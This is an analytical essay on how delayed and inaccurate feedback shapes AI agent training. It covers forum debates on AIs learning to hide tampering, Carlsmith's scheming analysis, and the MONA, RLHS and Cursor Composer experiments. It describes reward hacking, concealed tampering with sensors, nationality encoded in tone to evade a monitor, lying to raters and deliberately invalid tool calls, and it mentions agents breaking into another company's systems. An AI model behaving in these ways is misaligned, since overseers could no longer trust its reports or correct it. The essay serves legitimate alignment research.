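In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong, Edelman's main objection was that businesses would have to ignore the danger Christiano described. A few researchers might raise the alarm and nobody would listen because everything seemed to be going well. But the AIs would then have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, and Edelman expected at least some of the damage to come to light and cause alarm. Alternatively, everyone might accept that the danger was real and carry on anyway for fear of losing to competitors. He thought this, too, required tampering so well hidden that business leaders didn't expect it to hurt their profits.

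Christiano conceded much of this. He expected broad agreement that the risk existed, and he thought that any dangerous amount of tampering would almost certainly hurt profits and annoy people. He also doubted that AIs would be especially good at tampering until someone had trained them to be. But a business that notices a problem can leave the cause in place and use a little extra training to make a capable model stop doing whatever is costing money. That training teaches the model to avoid being caught. Christiano expected strong pressure to use it, with the least cautious organisations going first and others telling themselves that somebody else would do it if they didn't.

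Edelman then asked who would bear the harm. Climate change is hard to address because the people who burn fossil fuels bear almost none of the harm it causes. He thought that using a badly behaved AI was more like employing a dishonest worker or keeping shoddy accounts, which is dangerous mainly for the company itself, and companies already spend money to prevent it. Another commenter replied that most of the harm would fall on society, and said the overuse of antibiotics was a closer comparison. In the commenter's scenario, each firm does whatever makes its own AI stop committing visible accounting fraud, and regulators may even require the standard fix. Reported failures fall, but the AIs that remain have learned to appear honest.

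Edelman's argument works best for harm that reaches the firm soon and in a recognisable form. In the hosting job, the shop's owner will eventually notice an invoice from a second account, because the owner has to pay it. The owner probably won't notice that customers abroad left because pages loaded slowly, and has little financial reason to look for harm to people who were never customers. So the market pushes firms to check roughly what they could already check.

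### Staff work to short-term targets too

Barak objected that companies don't reward their engineers for profits ten years from now. An engineer proposes a feature and names a simple measure it should improve, such as how quickly a page loads. Someone writes the code, someone else reviews and tests it, and the company releases it to some of its users and checks whether the measure improved. He expected separate AIs to fill these roles, each with its own objective, and some to work against each other. For example, he expected the testing AI to be rewarded for finding bugs in the coding AI's work.

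He also questioned whether companies should keep training an AI once it was in use. An AI with the equivalent of thousands of years of practice could do the job like a consultant, with no stake in how the code was later received. If developers stopped training an AI at deployment, late incidents would never enter the training data.

Christiano agreed that companies would probably divide work among many AIs with short-term measures of success. He was fairly optimistic, though far from certain, that such a system could work beyond human level. He worried about who would settle disputes between the AIs. A testing AI that gets credit for finding serious bugs has a reason to exaggerate them, while the AI that wrote the code has a reason to explain them away. He compared the people in charge to non-experts overseeing senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. In real companies,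 managers can rely on experts because trust has built up over long periods, and no layperson could decide a technical dispute between two experts.

He didn't think that stopping training at release would solve the problem either. An AI that had learned to choose actions leading to high scores would keep choosing them after release. A sophisticated one might tamper with the sensors used to calculate its score, even if tampering had never raised its score in training. And if the AI started to behave differently after release, the company would probably be unhappy with the results and want to train it again.

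By the end, the two sides' views were fairly close. Christiano said he could accept a 75 per cent chance that none of this becomes a problem with current methods. He disagreed with 90 per cent but found it plausible, and he thought 99 per cent would be hard to defend. He also thought researchers could probably test whether training makes models refrain from tampering or only teaches them to pass evaluations.

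### What a month of consequences rewards

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses how far ahead such an agent would look. It defines an *incentivized episode* as the stretch of time after an action over which training can punish a model for ignoring the consequences. This episode can be longer than a run. If an agent finishes a job in an afternoon and the developer lowers its score six weeks later, after discovering altered logs, the episode is six weeks long. But it has to fit inside the training period, so a model whose training ends in June has never lost reward because of something that happened in August.

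If this stretch lasts a month, training puts direct pressure on the model to care about results up to a month away. A model that simply wants reward would then have a reason to help seize control of the scoring process, as long as doing so brought it reward within the month. Carlsmith says such models begin to resemble schemers in that respect.

However, no training can penalize a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the far future, and a model that gives up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies will score worse. This argument against very long-term goals is as strong for month-long episodes as for five-minute ones.

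Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes raise the risk somewhat. A model that has practised thinking about the consequences of its actions a month later will have better habits and knowledge for thinking about even later consequences, which it could use to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a vaguer sense that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but he says he can't justify it.

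A developer might instead use short runs to produce an agent that plans far ahead. If a company wants an agent to maximise next year's profit, it can't wait a year after each attempt. It can reward the agent today for behaviour that an assessor thinks will lead to profit next year, so no reward depends on what happens next year. The developer hopes the agent will come to care about next year's profit anyway, but the agent may learn only to please the assessor.

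This has a different weakness from training on a month of real results. An assessor may correctly predict that a plan will make a company successful in three years but be unable to tell whether it will also seriously harm outsiders. A score based on what actually happened after three years could reflect both. Carlsmith thinks the developer is more likely to give the agent a dangerous long-term goal by accident, because the assessor can't easily tell which goal might lie behind a good-looking plan. And if the method works, it deliberately gives the agent a goal that extends beyond anything its training could score.

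Tampering that is discovered late falls between the two cases. The job is short, as the developer intended, but the score depends on real events weeks later, so the developer has lengthened the episode without setting out to train on a long task.

### Feedback that teaches deception

Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith worry that inaccurate feedback will accidentally teach AIs to deceive people, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin summarised it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. This happens when a rater rewards the false report about the backups, even if the model had no wish to mislead at the start. Cotra's argument doesn't depend on the developer discovering anything late.

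Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* outlines the wider worry that developers who rely on trial-and-error training, without understanding what goes on inside the model, could create AIs with aims nobody intended. Such AIs might then deceive, manipulate and overpower people to achieve those aims.

Long tasks make inaccurate feedback more common. A bilingual reader will catch most false claims about a translated letter, but a reviewer who reads the final report on three weeks of changes to servers and backups has to accept many more statements without checking them. Each of those statements could earn a better score if it is false. The developer can check results later, which exposes some of the lies but leads to the problem that Christiano described, or score the work at once and accept that the reviewer will sometimes reward a lie.

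### "A week or a month at most"

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, answered Cotra and Carlsmith in the same interview, published in June 2026. He stressed that he was speaking for himself. He agreed that developers could easily accidentally train AIs to be deceptive, and thought it might even be likely. But he said developers would not do reinforcement learning on runs that last a year, only "maybe" on runs of "a week or a month at most".

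Shah therefore expected that, by default, an AI would take whatever chances it had to get a high score by the end of that week or month. Taking over the world makes sense only for an AI with much longer-range and more ambitious goals. He accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he knew of no argument that ruled it out, but he didn't think people should expect it by default.

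His figure was a guess about what developers will do, and he didn't say how long Google DeepMind's training runs are now. The transcript is less definite than a shortened version some readers have quoted, in which developers are, for now, training over "a week at most". He also didn't say whether he meant clock time or human working time. He probably meant clock time, in which case a lot could happen in a month, since agents often work several times faster than people.

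Developers don't appear to publish the length of the runs they train models on. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote, in a statement about monitoring models as they work, that its long-running models may act over hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI may also train on runs longer than a week, but that doesn't follow from the statement, because a developer can train a model on short runs and then let it work for longer.

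In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, says he presumes that AI companies already do this kind of training. He describes reinforcement learning on small research tasks that run in a sealed computing environment and that a program can score, such as improving a tiny language model using eight AI chips. These tasks also give feedback on partial progress, for example when a model is halfway to doubling the speed of training. Greenblatt expects the skills to transfer fairly well, though not perfectly, to larger research projects. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this would work as well for ideas whose value takes longer to show. The little public information therefore fits Shah's guess, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

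### How much his reply answers

Shah's argument makes it look less likely that an AI that learns to cheat would go on to try to take over the world, and Carlsmith's point about the galaxies supports him. Even training on a year of consequences would not directly reward an AI for wanting power in the distant future.

But run length isn't the only thing that matters, because tampering discovered late can let events from well after a run affect training. A developer could train only on jobs that last an afternoon and still punish faults that took six months to appear. It could also keep records of old incidents and use them to train its next model, so the delay might exceed the whole training period of either model. To know how far ahead an agent has reason to look, one would have to ask developers how long their runs are and how late they still change scores or add incidents to the training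 data.

An AI that wants a high score this week might also respond to rewards much further off. Redwood Research considers *retroactive reward*, in which someone stores a record of the AI's actions and reinforces them far in the future, and also people or other AIs who promise to run simulations of the AI to influence what it does now. Developers already routinely put models into simulated high-stakes situations, so a model has some reason to wonder whether its own situation is real. These possibilities are too speculative to overturn Shah's default prediction, but they make it less certain that such an AI would care only about rewards it receives this week.

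An agent can also do serious harm within a week. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Greenblatt discuss the attack as a case of reward hacking and disagree about whether such behaviour could grow into an attempt to take over the world.

In his reply, Shah doesn't answer a milder claim, that the training signal for instructions gets worse as tasks get longer. If anything, he accepts it, because he expects agents to learn to get a high score by the end of the period, whether or not they have done what the principal wanted. A shorter period limits the ambitions that training can directly reward, but it also excludes more of the results that the principal cares about. If the developer of the hosting agent scored each job after a month, an agent of the kind Shah predicts would have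 no reason to care whether the smaller database kept working through the autumn.

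## Judging steps in advance, simulating consequences, or waiting for them

A developer who wants the hosting agent to plan for the autumn weekend can rely on an engineer's forecast, simulate the weekend, or wait for real users' reactions and keep retraining the model.

Researchers have worked out all three ideas in some detail, but they disagree about basic points. Those who favour prediction want to keep observed results from raters because an agent can manipulate results, while those who favour simulation want raters to see results before rating because an agent can manipulate predictions. A company that trains on real users argues that simulated users always introduce errors.

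### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma, Lindner, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a detailed version of step approval in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high score, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two actions that work only in combination. It is often harder to catch, because early actions can weaken the checks on later ones and training can find long strategies that no human understands. Most work on better oversight aims to help raters understand more of what agents do, whereas MONA is meant to keep the agent to strategies that its overseer already understands.

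In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T)

Here r(i) is the reward for action i, T is the last action in the run, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to zero, which removes everything after r(i), and adds an approval term:

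r(i) + A(i)

The approval A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The training algorithm therefore optimizes each action only for its own approval, and the overseer considers consequences as far ahead as they can when estimating it.

Hiding servers in a second hosting account takes two steps. Opening the account saves nothing, so it earns 0. Moving the servers into it shrinks the invoice that the owner sees, which might earn 10. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits opening the account with 0 + 10 = 10, which makes the agent more likely to do it. Under MONA, opening the account earns 0 plus the engineer's approval, which might be −1 if the engineer sees no use for a second account. Training then doesn't reward the agent for opening the account, even if it knows exactly how the trick works.

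The engineer still has to mark down the move itself, because if the shop already has a second account, moving servers into it takes one step and earns 10 immediately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent could find the groundwork for a hack by accident and then exploit it, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

In practice, the developer lets the agent finish the run, cuts the record into single actions, adds the approval for each one, and updates the model as if every action had been a whole run. The approval needn't be quick, and overseers could set up a prediction market or commission a research project before they decide. But they must not base their approval on what happened after the action.

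The MONA paper also proves that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning can gain by controlling every later state and reward, while an agent under MONA can gain only by controlling the immediate result of its action and the two scores for that action. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to persuade the engineer that a bad action is good, but no reason to prepare today to fool the engineer next week. The proof covers only what training rewards, so a model that has picked up a motive from somewhere else may still pursue a long scheme.

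### Two-step tests and a small grid

Process-based supervision, in which raters score the steps of a model's work, is older than MONA, and researchers had tried it on maths problems by 2022. Scoring the steps does not by itself stop later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, so an agent can learn steps that look good to the rater and also set up a high final score dishonestly. To isolate the effect of later rewards, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same step ratings in three environments.

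In the coding environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model rates whether the tests are correct but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The code is scored by how many of the agent's own tests it passes. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but weak tests, such as a set that all have the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that were held back from training. MONA agents had lower measured scores but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method. They first had to tell the model that it was "a bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it, and they believe this affected its learning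 in subtle ways.

In the loan environment, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that hint at it. The dataset is deliberately built so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents scored roughly that. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher, although the monitor detected almost no hints of nationality in their summaries.

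The ordinary agents had learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of their summaries. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". Changing only "Welsh" to "English" led the agent to warn that the applicant had very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities across many applications greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect the MONA agents' scores.

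The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide its references to nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded open references to nationality, and the agent still hid them. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in both boxes and score twice. A run can last 50 moves, which made it possible to vary how far ahead training looked. When training looked one move ahead and the overseer was perfect, the agent pushed in a single box. When training looked further ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. With random errors in the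 overseer's approval, training had to look further ahead for the agent to do the job at all, but even with large errors there was a setting at which it did the job well without cheating.

These results are good evidence that later reward can cause cheating even when someone rates every step, and that removing the later reward can help. They don't show whether the method works across several hundred server commands, because the two environments with language models have only two steps each and the longer environment is a toy.

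### What approval costs

A MONA agent will almost always collect less measured reward than an agent trained in the ordinary way. In the coding environment it lost nothing of value, because the extra points came from weak tests. In the loan environment the agents gave up the points that came from discrimination, as intended. Elsewhere, the lost points could come from good ideas that no overseer would have thought of. The MONA paper's example is move 37 in the second game between Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer who rated each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

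How much performance MONA sacrifices depends on the overseer. The MONA paper proves that approval from a perfect overseer sacrifices none, and that approval based on how well an expert would do from each position produces an agent at least as good as that expert. The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which it said developers could still manage by monitoring them and correcting reward hacks as they appeared. Agents now take on much longer jobs, so that advice may not hold for long.

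Someone also has to supply the approvals. If the hosting job takes 300 commands and an engineer needs a minute to judge each one, rating a single run takes five hours. Rating 100,000 practice runs would take 500,000 hours, so a model would have to do most of the rating.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested automatic approval on the grid. Heath started from data that the original team had released from an experiment with a small neural network, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple statistical models, one predicting proper behaviour and one predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the job properly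 only 11.9 per cent of the time.

Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. These agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most of the versions only once. With more training, they might have become competent or learned to block the camera. The experiment mainly shows that MONA's near-perfect result on the grid relied on a near-perfect overseer.

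### Should the overseer see what happened?

Approval can depend on results to varying degrees, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to become less safe the more it does. A very cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the action is, assuming the agent will continue, but doesn't watch what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of approval in their main experiments and expect it to often be the right choice. An overseer could also finish the job in a simulator, or let the agent finish it there, and base approval on the outcome. If the overseer lets the agent finish in the real world and passes the final reward back to each action, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

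The loan experiment included a version of the simulator idea. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the resulting score was used as approval for the summary. This removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later self. But the agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

This result bears on a 2020 argument between Ngo and Shah. Ngo thought that judging actions without seeing their effects was a serious handicap. When an agent sends an email, for example, an ordinary developer can wait to see the reply before giving a reward, while step approval requires an immediate judgement. Shah answered that an overseer could wait until the run had ended, review all of it, and then rate each action separately.

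Ngo replied that this would bring back the agent's reason to mislead. Suppose the hosting agent takes 50 actions that together convince the engineer that the job went brilliantly. An engineer who then rates each action will rate all 50 highly, which reinforces the same actions as giving one high score at the end and letting the algorithm assign the credit. Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the overseer shouldn't wait that many actions before rating.

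Shah preferred approval mainly because he thought a small mistake in a score for results could reward a catastrophe, while a small mistake in approving actions was unlikely to. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points and never finished the race. A person approving its actions would have stopped approving them once they saw the boat circling.

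The experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo on approval that depends on results, and the paper, whose senior author was Shah, advises against such approval. Ngo also had an objection that applies to overseers who only predict results. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and if they imagine it accurately enough, the propaganda may work on them too. Ngo argued that predictions too vague for that will probably also be too vague to teach the agent skilled work.

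Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with prediction markets. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict that the agent will score well. Their prediction could then lead the overseer to approve a trick the overseer never saw. Withholding real results from the overseer therefore doesn't fully remove their influence, because accurate forecasts reintroduce some of it.

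### Showing the rater a simulated future

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton University (2025) see the forecast as the weak point. When people rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, they are partly guessing how well its advice will turn out. What the chatbot has just told them affects that guess, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

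In one shopping example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on offer has it. If the chatbot says that two of them do, the customer leaves happy, buys one and discovers at home that it lacks 8K. Training on the rating from the end of the conversation rewards the lie, because the customer gives that rating before finding out.

The remedy is to simulate the consequences of a conversation before rating it. The customer, who may be a person or a model playing one, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model, called the world model, then generates what happens next, for instance that the television turns out not to be 8K. The rater scores the conversation after this simulated outcome.

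Formally, the two kinds of rating average the same quantity over different beliefs. Let U(s) be what the customer gets from the decision if the facts are s:

foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

Suppose a television is worth 0.8 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and the true chance that it is 8K is 10 per cent. The chatbot's lie raises the customer's estimate to 90 per cent. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, so the chatbot gets a good rating. The hindsight value is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.82, whatever the chatbot said. An honest chatbot would have led the customer to buy nothing, worth 0, so the lie scores lower than honesty in hindsight.

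This protection doesn't require an accurate world model. Liang and colleagues argue that it works even if the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation. A simulator that greatly overestimates how many televisions are 8K will produce some bad ratings, but the chatbot can't increase the error through what it tells the customer.

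The tests of the method used chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each option, while the customer had to ask. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each subject, the simulated customers chose the better conversation in each of 11,000 pairs.

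They then compared the customers' ratings with a measure of how well the customers had done. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

With immediate ratings, the shopping chatbot's satisfaction scores rose throughout training while customers' real results fell, and in the end the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The study then tested partial hindsight, where the rater learns only some of what happened, much as a real buyer would, and full or "oracle" hindsight, where the rater learns everything about the outcome. With partial hindsight, both satisfaction and real results rose, and the gap between them became much smaller. With full hindsight,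 the two were in line. It is encouraging that partial hindsight works, because no simulation of a long job could reveal everything.

In an accompanying online study with human participants, the chatbots trained with hindsight led to objectively better choices and greater satisfaction than those trained on immediate ratings.

Training on the shopping task changed how the models behaved on other tasks. On tests of truthfulness, flattery and respect for privacy, the chatbots trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training, and worse than the chatbots trained with hindsight. Carlsmith had left open how far dishonesty learned from bad ratings spreads, and in these small models it spread at least from selling televisions to answering general questions.

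### Two experiments, each built for its own method

Farquhar and colleagues describe the Princeton method as a way to deal with flattery, which takes only one step, and offer the frozen-model experiment as an example of how hindsight can fail over several steps. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to rely on foresight and handle single-step hacks by other means, such as better tools for raters. But their own proof shows that a MONA agent can still gain by influencing its overseer's forecast, which is the problem Liang and colleagues set out to solve.

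Each team chose a setting that suits its method. The final score in the loan environment is flawed because it rewards decisions based on nationality, so an overseer who looks at that score will approve of the wrong decisions. In the shopping environment, the final score is sound because a customer who wanted 8K is worse off without it and the chatbot can't change what the television does, so the danger comes entirely from what the chatbot says beforehand.

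Whether a rater should see the outcome therefore depends on whether the agent can more easily influence the rater's forecast or the outcome the rater will see. A chatbot that recommends televisions can influence only the forecast, but the hosting agent can influence both, by writing the engineer a confident report and disabling the alarm that would record an outage. So far, neither experiment shows which danger is greater when an agent can do both. A more useful comparison would test the two methods against each other with such an agent.

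### A new model every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers normally train such models in simulated computing environments, which has worked very well. A simulated computer can be close to a real one, but a simulated user always introduces errors, so Cursor prefers to learn from real users.

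The company releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' work with it, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks that the new version hasn't become worse on standard tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The company wants it to be fast so that each version learns from its own behaviour rather than an older version's. Each update also needs a lot of data because the rewards are noisy.

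Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users. By Cursor's own figures, the share of the agent's edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The report doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. The figures suggest that fast feedback from users can improve a model a little, but they don't show how well the edits worked months later.

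Composer also learned to cheat using tool calls, the instructions a model issues to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer avoided low scores by deliberately issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other hack looked like good behaviour, because Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The company noticed in its monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. This complicates Herd's proposal that agents should check with their principals as they work. An agent can ask because the answer matters or because asking is safer for its score, and a developer who rewards all questions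 alike will get more of both kinds.

Jackson and colleagues think hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores their reactions. But they also think hacks are harder to sustain, since users trying to get work done will object. They treat each hack as a bug report, which works for failures that annoy users or show up in the statistics. Christiano worried about this repair process because training on the failures people find gives little assurance about the ones they miss. Failures can be missed because an edit may stay in the code either because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again.

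The company says users currently react within about an hour of an edit. It expects agents to work for longer in the background and return to the user perhaps every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting their training to this.

Their point about quality is plausible, but only for what the user can see when the agent returns. A finished program can still contain a fault that appears six weeks later. At one version every five hours, the company could have released about 200 newer versions by then. The complaint would concern a model that hardly anyone still used, and the company would have lost the close match between a version and its results.

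### The hosting bill under each method

With step approval, an engineer who asks when the shop is busiest will give the move to the smaller database a low rating. The engineer rates the move to cheaper backup storage separately, so nobody has to work out later which of several hundred commands did the harm. But the agent learns only about consequences its overseer can foresee. If the engineer shares the agent's mistaken belief that the servers are idle, the agent earns approval for turning them off.

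With simulated hindsight, the developer sends a copy of the autumn traffic to the smaller database, then breaks a disk to see whether the backups restore. The rater watches both tests fail and gives the job a low rating. This takes a few hours, whereas the real events might be months or years away. However, a single rating doesn't identify which commands caused the failures, and the simulation would reveal the slow pages abroad only if someone had thought to include customers there. The agent might also learn to prepare only for the simulated weekend.

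A developer who waits for real users learns about the bill within a day and about angry owners soon afterwards. They would learn about the autumn outage hundreds of versions too late, and about the failed restore even later. However, this method has an advantage in detecting the customers who left. A company that runs two versions of an agent in thousands of shops might notice a small loss of foreign orders that one owner couldn't distinguish from ordinary variation, as long as the company records where the orders come from.

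| Problem | Step approval | Simulated hindsight | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Replaces the result with a forecast | Replaces the result with a simulated one | Works when users react within hours |
| Finding the cause | Rates each action separately | Rates the whole job, so it helps little | Can compare versions, but rarely single actions |
| Results after training | Covers those the overseer foresees | Covers those the simulation includes | Can help only to train a later version |
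| Unobserved results | Covers those the overseer thinks of | Covers those someone thinks to simulate | Can reveal small harms across many users, if someone records them |

A developer could use late results to improve the overseer instead of scoring the agent. An engineer who has seen several shops fail in autumn will rate the same move lower the following spring, even if nobody ever lowers the agent's score for a particular outage. The engineer's approval is still a forecast, but it is a better one, and real results slowly affect training through it. An agent that hid the outages would therefore leave the engineer as optimistic the next year as before.

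## Whether one late result can teach thousands of actions

An engineer can learn a lot from one failed autumn weekend by finding out why the shop went down. A training algorithm usually gets only the result, such as 1 if the shop stayed up and 0 if it didn't, and has to spread that number over everything the agent did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. Agent runs now take from 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one message from the model and the response from its environment, and they often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

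### One number for every command

At each point in a run, a language model gives every possible next action a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Policy-gradient* methods raise the probabilities of actions that went well and lower those of actions that went badly. For a run of T actions, they change the model's internal numbers in proportion to

A(1)·∇log π(a₁|s₁) + A(2)·∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + A(T)·∇log π(a_T|s_T)

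Here π(a|s) is the probability the model gives action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises that probability fastest. A(t) is the advantage estimate for action t. Training can distinguish better actions from worse ones only as well as these T estimates do.

Many developers get the estimates from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a run with reward R, in a group of runs at the same task, the estimate is

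A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every action in a run gets the same advantage estimate. Suppose the hosting agent attempts a job eight times, succeeding in three runs (reward 1) and failing in five (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The advantage estimate is (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, for each action in the successful runs, and (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77, for each action in the failed runs.

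Suppose that in one of the successful runs the agent switched off an alarm early. That was reckless, but nothing went wrong, so the command gets +1.29 along with all the sensible ones. In one of the failed runs, the agent worked well until it made a fatal mistake at command 250, so the 249 good commands before it each get −0.77.

Some of these errors cancel out over many runs. If the agent switched off the alarm in two of the three successful runs and four of the five failed ones, the total is 2 × 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −0.5, and training makes the command slightly less likely. So GRPO will tend to discourage a harmful command, as long as the harm lowers the score and the agent sometimes does something else. If the agent switched off the alarm in all eight runs, the total would be zero, and the group would give training no signal against the mistake because it would include no run without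 it.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of GRPO in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It judges every action against the average result expected at the start of the job, even though the expected result changes along the way. Once the agent has broken the database, the run may score below average even if the agent then makes the best repair it can, in which case training discourages the repair.

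### How many runs a small effect takes to show

Suppose that one command raises a job's chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent. The standard formula for telling two such rates apart requires this many runs with the command, and as many again without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A command that raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent would need only about 385 runs of each kind. Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many runs.

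Training adds up many small updates without testing whether each command's effect is statistically significant, and the same kind of command may appear in thousands of different tasks. But the updates are still noisy, because everything else the agent did in a run also affects the score. The problem is worst when 300 commands each matter a little, which is closer to most long jobs than the mildest case, where one decision settles the outcome.

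Zhang proves that even with unlimited runs, a record of what an agent read, did and scored sometimes can't show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarted a server in half of its runs, and every run succeeded. A hidden fault, which isn't in the record, was present in exactly the runs with a restart. The record would be the same in two opposite cases. In the first, the restarts rescued the runs with the fault and would have been harmless in the others, so restarting raises the average success rate by 50 points. In the second, the fault was harmless and a restart would have ruined the healthy runs, so restarting lowers the rate by 50 points.

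A developer can test whether an action deserves credit for a result by going back to the same moment and trying both that action and the alternative. The developer has to restore the environment as well as the conversation, because the same text can occur under different hidden conditions. A developer can restore a simulated server from a saved copy, but can't return a real shop to the first week of spring. The most reliable way to assign credit is therefore least available for the jobs with the slowest results.

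### What delay does on its own

Attribution is hard in these examples even though the score arrives when the run ends. The effect of delay is clearer where attribution is easy, as in the web advertising example in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013). A system has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. Each result arrives with a time stamp that shows which choice it belongs to.

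They measure *regret*, which is how much less reward a learner collects than it would have collected by making the best single choice every time. If outcomes follow a fixed random pattern, delay adds to the regret without multiplying it:

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + the sum over all options i of Δ(i)·G(i)

Δ(i) is how much less reward option i gives on average than the best option, and G(i) is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at any one time. Suppose the agent chooses between two kinds of backup storage, and the cheaper kind gives 0.1 less reward per job on average. If there are never more than 1,000 jobs with cheap storage awaiting results, the delay reduces total reward by at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. This limit is the same whether the agent does ten thousand jobs or ten million.

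The method behind this bound keeps a queue of results for each option. An ordinary learning algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, takes its results from these queues. When it needs a result for an option whose queue is empty, the method keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. Since all results for an option come from the same probability distribution, it doesn't matter that they arrive late or out of order.

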